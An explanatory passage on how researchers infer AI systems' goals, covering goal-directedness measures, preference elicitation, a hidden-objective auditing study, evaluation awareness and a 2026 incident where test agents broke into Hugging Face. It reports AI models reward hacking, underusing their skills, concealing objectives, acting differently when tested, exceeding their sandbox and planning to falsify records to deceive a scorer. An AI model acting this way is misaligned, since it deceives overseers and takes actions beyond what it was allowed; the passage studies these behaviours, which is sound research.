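Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This would resemble the association between walls and coins in CoinRun, but they didn't test this explanation against the model's training data. The key also affected the model's behavior much less than the wall affected the CoinRun program's. The CoinRun program ran to the wall instead of collecting the coin. In the mazes where the door was gone, the language model nearly always reached the goal, sometimes picking up the key on the way.

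Other systems seem to know what people want and do something else anyway. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. It read the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before they act, and found that the models were aware that users didn't want them to cheat but still did. Explaining the task to them more clearly would not have helped much.

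For *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) invited the public to submit clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. This suggests that catching an agent doing something odd is much easier than making a strong case about its goal, although the other submissions were not necessarily wrong and the figures do not measure how often agents misbehave.

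### Failing and not trying

If a model does a task badly, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Most measures of goal-directedness can't distinguish these, because they count success as the evidence for a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness instead as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate

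goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as it can and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. They can't see the heights and have to measure them. Picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 16 centimetres on average, and the best tower is 18.

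| | Skilled model | Clumsy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average tower if it used its measuring skill fully | 17.6 cm | 16.8 cm |
| Average tower it actually builds | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

The clumsy model is doing its best, while the skilled one achieves only half the improvement its skill makes possible. Someone who saw only the towers would think the models were equally motivated.

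It is difficult to find out what a model could do if it tried, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In their version of the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error, typically of 10 per cent. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, and averaging four measurements would halve the typical error. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times with errors of that size, always choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used these simulations to estimate how well the model could perform given its measuring skill, and compared that estimate with the towers it built.

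Three other tasks worked in the same way. In the first, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In the second, it also had to build the towers. To make this harder, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and one time in five the model received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third task combined all of this with measuring.

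Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness even on these small tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and carried on without doing so.

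The goal-directedness scores separated effort from success. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost flawless when told exactly which towers to build, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks and was similar in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with encouragement, its performance wasn't close to what its skills allowed.

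The method depends on models trying their hardest at the small tasks. If a model measures carelessly on those too, the researchers will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that short tasks need less persistence than long ones. They also checked whether having more text to deal with explained the models' worse performance on the larger tasks, and found that it didn't.

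A greater limitation is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may do that very well. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't fully directed at tall towers, but not whether it is directed at something else. An experimenter could test this by adding a command that takes ten measurements at once. If the model used it every time, its earlier carelessness would look more like an attempt to save steps than indifference to the tower.

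### Right moves on a wrong map

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, as the faulty thermostat is if we describe it as aiming at 20°C. To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues recorded the maze-solving model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict from this activity what was in each square of the maze. The probe got about 70 per cent of the squares right. It tended to spread the positions of the model and the goal over several neighbouring squares, but its best estimates were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

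Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Decoding a model's map of the maze is a promising way to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal, but the evidence is mixed. If the model were acting on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real maze does. Averaged over the five maze sizes, however, 87 per cent of the moves were right in the real maze and only 82.5 per cent were right on the map. The researchers think this is because they limited the probe to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, more moves were right on the decoded maps than in the real maze, but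 allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

Researchers also changed the model's internal activity to see whether this affected its moves. Changing one layer at a time had no effect, but changing all the layers did. So the probe may have detected information about the maze that the model contains but doesn't use in that form.

### Preferences from forced choices

Unlike these experiments, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for goals that a model has in every conversation, whatever the prompt. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

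They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, so the result was a probability. They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain all the probabilities at once. In their statistical model, every outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which represents how much the utility wavers from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

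P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this scheme better, and their preferences were more consistent, with fewer cycles such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report that some of the values are disturbing, such as a model valuing its own existence above human wellbeing.

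The consistency needs an explanation, because random answers would not produce it. But a lack of cycles doesn't show that a model values anything. A program that always picked the longer of two sentences would never produce a cycle either, and a language model might similarly rank outcomes by how pleasant or approved of they sound in its training text. Answering "A" also doesn't bring about the outcome it stands for, so an experimenter would have to give the model a way to bring an outcome about before running a disturbance test.

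Answers to such questions also depend on how they are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models' expressed preferences varied a great deal with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues expected some of this variation, so they swapped the order of the options and averaged the results. Averaging removes the bias towards one position but can hide how large it was. If a model picks the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it is option A and 30 per cent when it is option B, the average of 60 per cent suggests a mild preference for parrots, even though the order of the options affected the model's choices more than that preference did.

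Forcing a choice also makes a model pick a letter when it would otherwise have said that it had no preference or declined to answer, and these picks count in the calculation like any others. A preference that disappears when the model may say "neither" is a poor guide to what the model will do when nobody is making it choose.

### A hidden objective

To test how well people can detect a learned goal, it helps to have a system whose goal someone already knows. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic made one by training a language model to seek high ratings from *reward models*, programs that developers use during training to predict how much people would like an answer.

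Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and to keep quiet about its objective when users asked. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had only read about. This is the best evidence that it had learned a goal rather than a list of tricks, because the goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly predicted behaviour that the researchers had never rewarded. On a selected-effect account, the training had not selected for those further tricks.

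Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of conversation with the model, searches of the data and analysis of its internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the objective.

One team's failure doesn't show that behaviour alone could never have revealed the objective, since another team with the same access might have succeeded. The researchers themselves later drew it out in conversation. The model concealed its objective when writing as the assistant, but revealed much more when they got it to write the user's side of the exchange. Its behaviour therefore did contain the evidence, although few people would think to look for it there.

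The formal results on inferring rewards concern an observer who has seen everything a system would do and still can't tell which of several goals it has. The fourth team had the more ordinary difficulty of not knowing what to look for. Someone who asks for a cake recipe and gets one with chocolate in it has no reason to suspect a wider pattern, and little reason to guess that the pattern involves reward models. The other teams got that idea from the training data and could then check it against the model's behavior.

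### When a model recognises a test

The hidden-objective model tried to conceal something because researchers had trained it to. A model might also recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. As with the coin and the wall, if every situation in which a model behaves well also looks like a test, its record fits both "behave well" and "behave well when someone is checking".

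OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train deception out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They also measured how often the models took what they call covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. After the training, covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of test runs in o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025).

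The training may have come less close to solving the problem than these figures suggest, because the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. To find out whether this suspicion affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited their chains of thought and let them continue from there. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed the suspicion of a test and less common when they added it.

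The experiment shows that recognising a test affected what the models did, but not how much it contributed to the fall in covert actions. The researchers say they can't rule out a substantial contribution. They could count only the suspicions that a model wrote down, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, just as the CoinRun program followed the wall without describing it.

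Observers can deal with this with the method that worked in CoinRun, which is to separate the two things that usually occur together. They would need some tests that a model takes for ordinary work and some ordinary work that it takes for a test. Imitating ordinary work convincingly gets harder as models get better at noticing details, so observers also have reason to study what models do in real use.

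### Inferring a motive after the event

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

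The agents' behavior before the break-in is part of the evidence for this. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without solving it. An agent that only wanted the answer could have stopped there, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. This resembles an experiment in which someone gives a system what it supposedly wants and watches whether it keeps searching.

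Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, that the rest of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR had an AI model read those of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label their reasons. An agent could have more than one reason.

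| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers do little to decide between the two accounts of the motive, because at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two labels. METR's conclusion depends more on the AI model's judgement of each agent's main motive. The model judged that about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. If 15 of those 60 belonged in the other group, the two motives would be about equally common. METR says that it was often unclear which motive an agent had,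 and that agents looking for records may have wanted them for something other than copying a solution.

METR also had no time to check the labels carefully. It had made them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

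The agents made elaborate plans to deceive the scorer by falsifying the records of their actions, but METR found that they showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at them. They also wrote openly that what they were doing was outside the task they had been set. This is some evidence that they weren't writing their chains of thought for an audience, although the chains of thought may still have left out some of their reasons.

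Both the agents' actions and their reasoning therefore strongly support the claim that they were after something to do with passing the test. The claim that they cared more about the scorer than about solutions is plausible but much less well supported. Even the broader claim doesn't explain everything they did. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own results to get information for the others. Several of these believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget after others urged it to. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen.

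An experiment could have revealed more about the agents' goals than the records did. The investigators could have put fresh copies of the agents in a sealed replica of the same network, told some exactly how the scorer worked, given others a complete set of solutions, and seen which group left Hugging Face alone. They could not do this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
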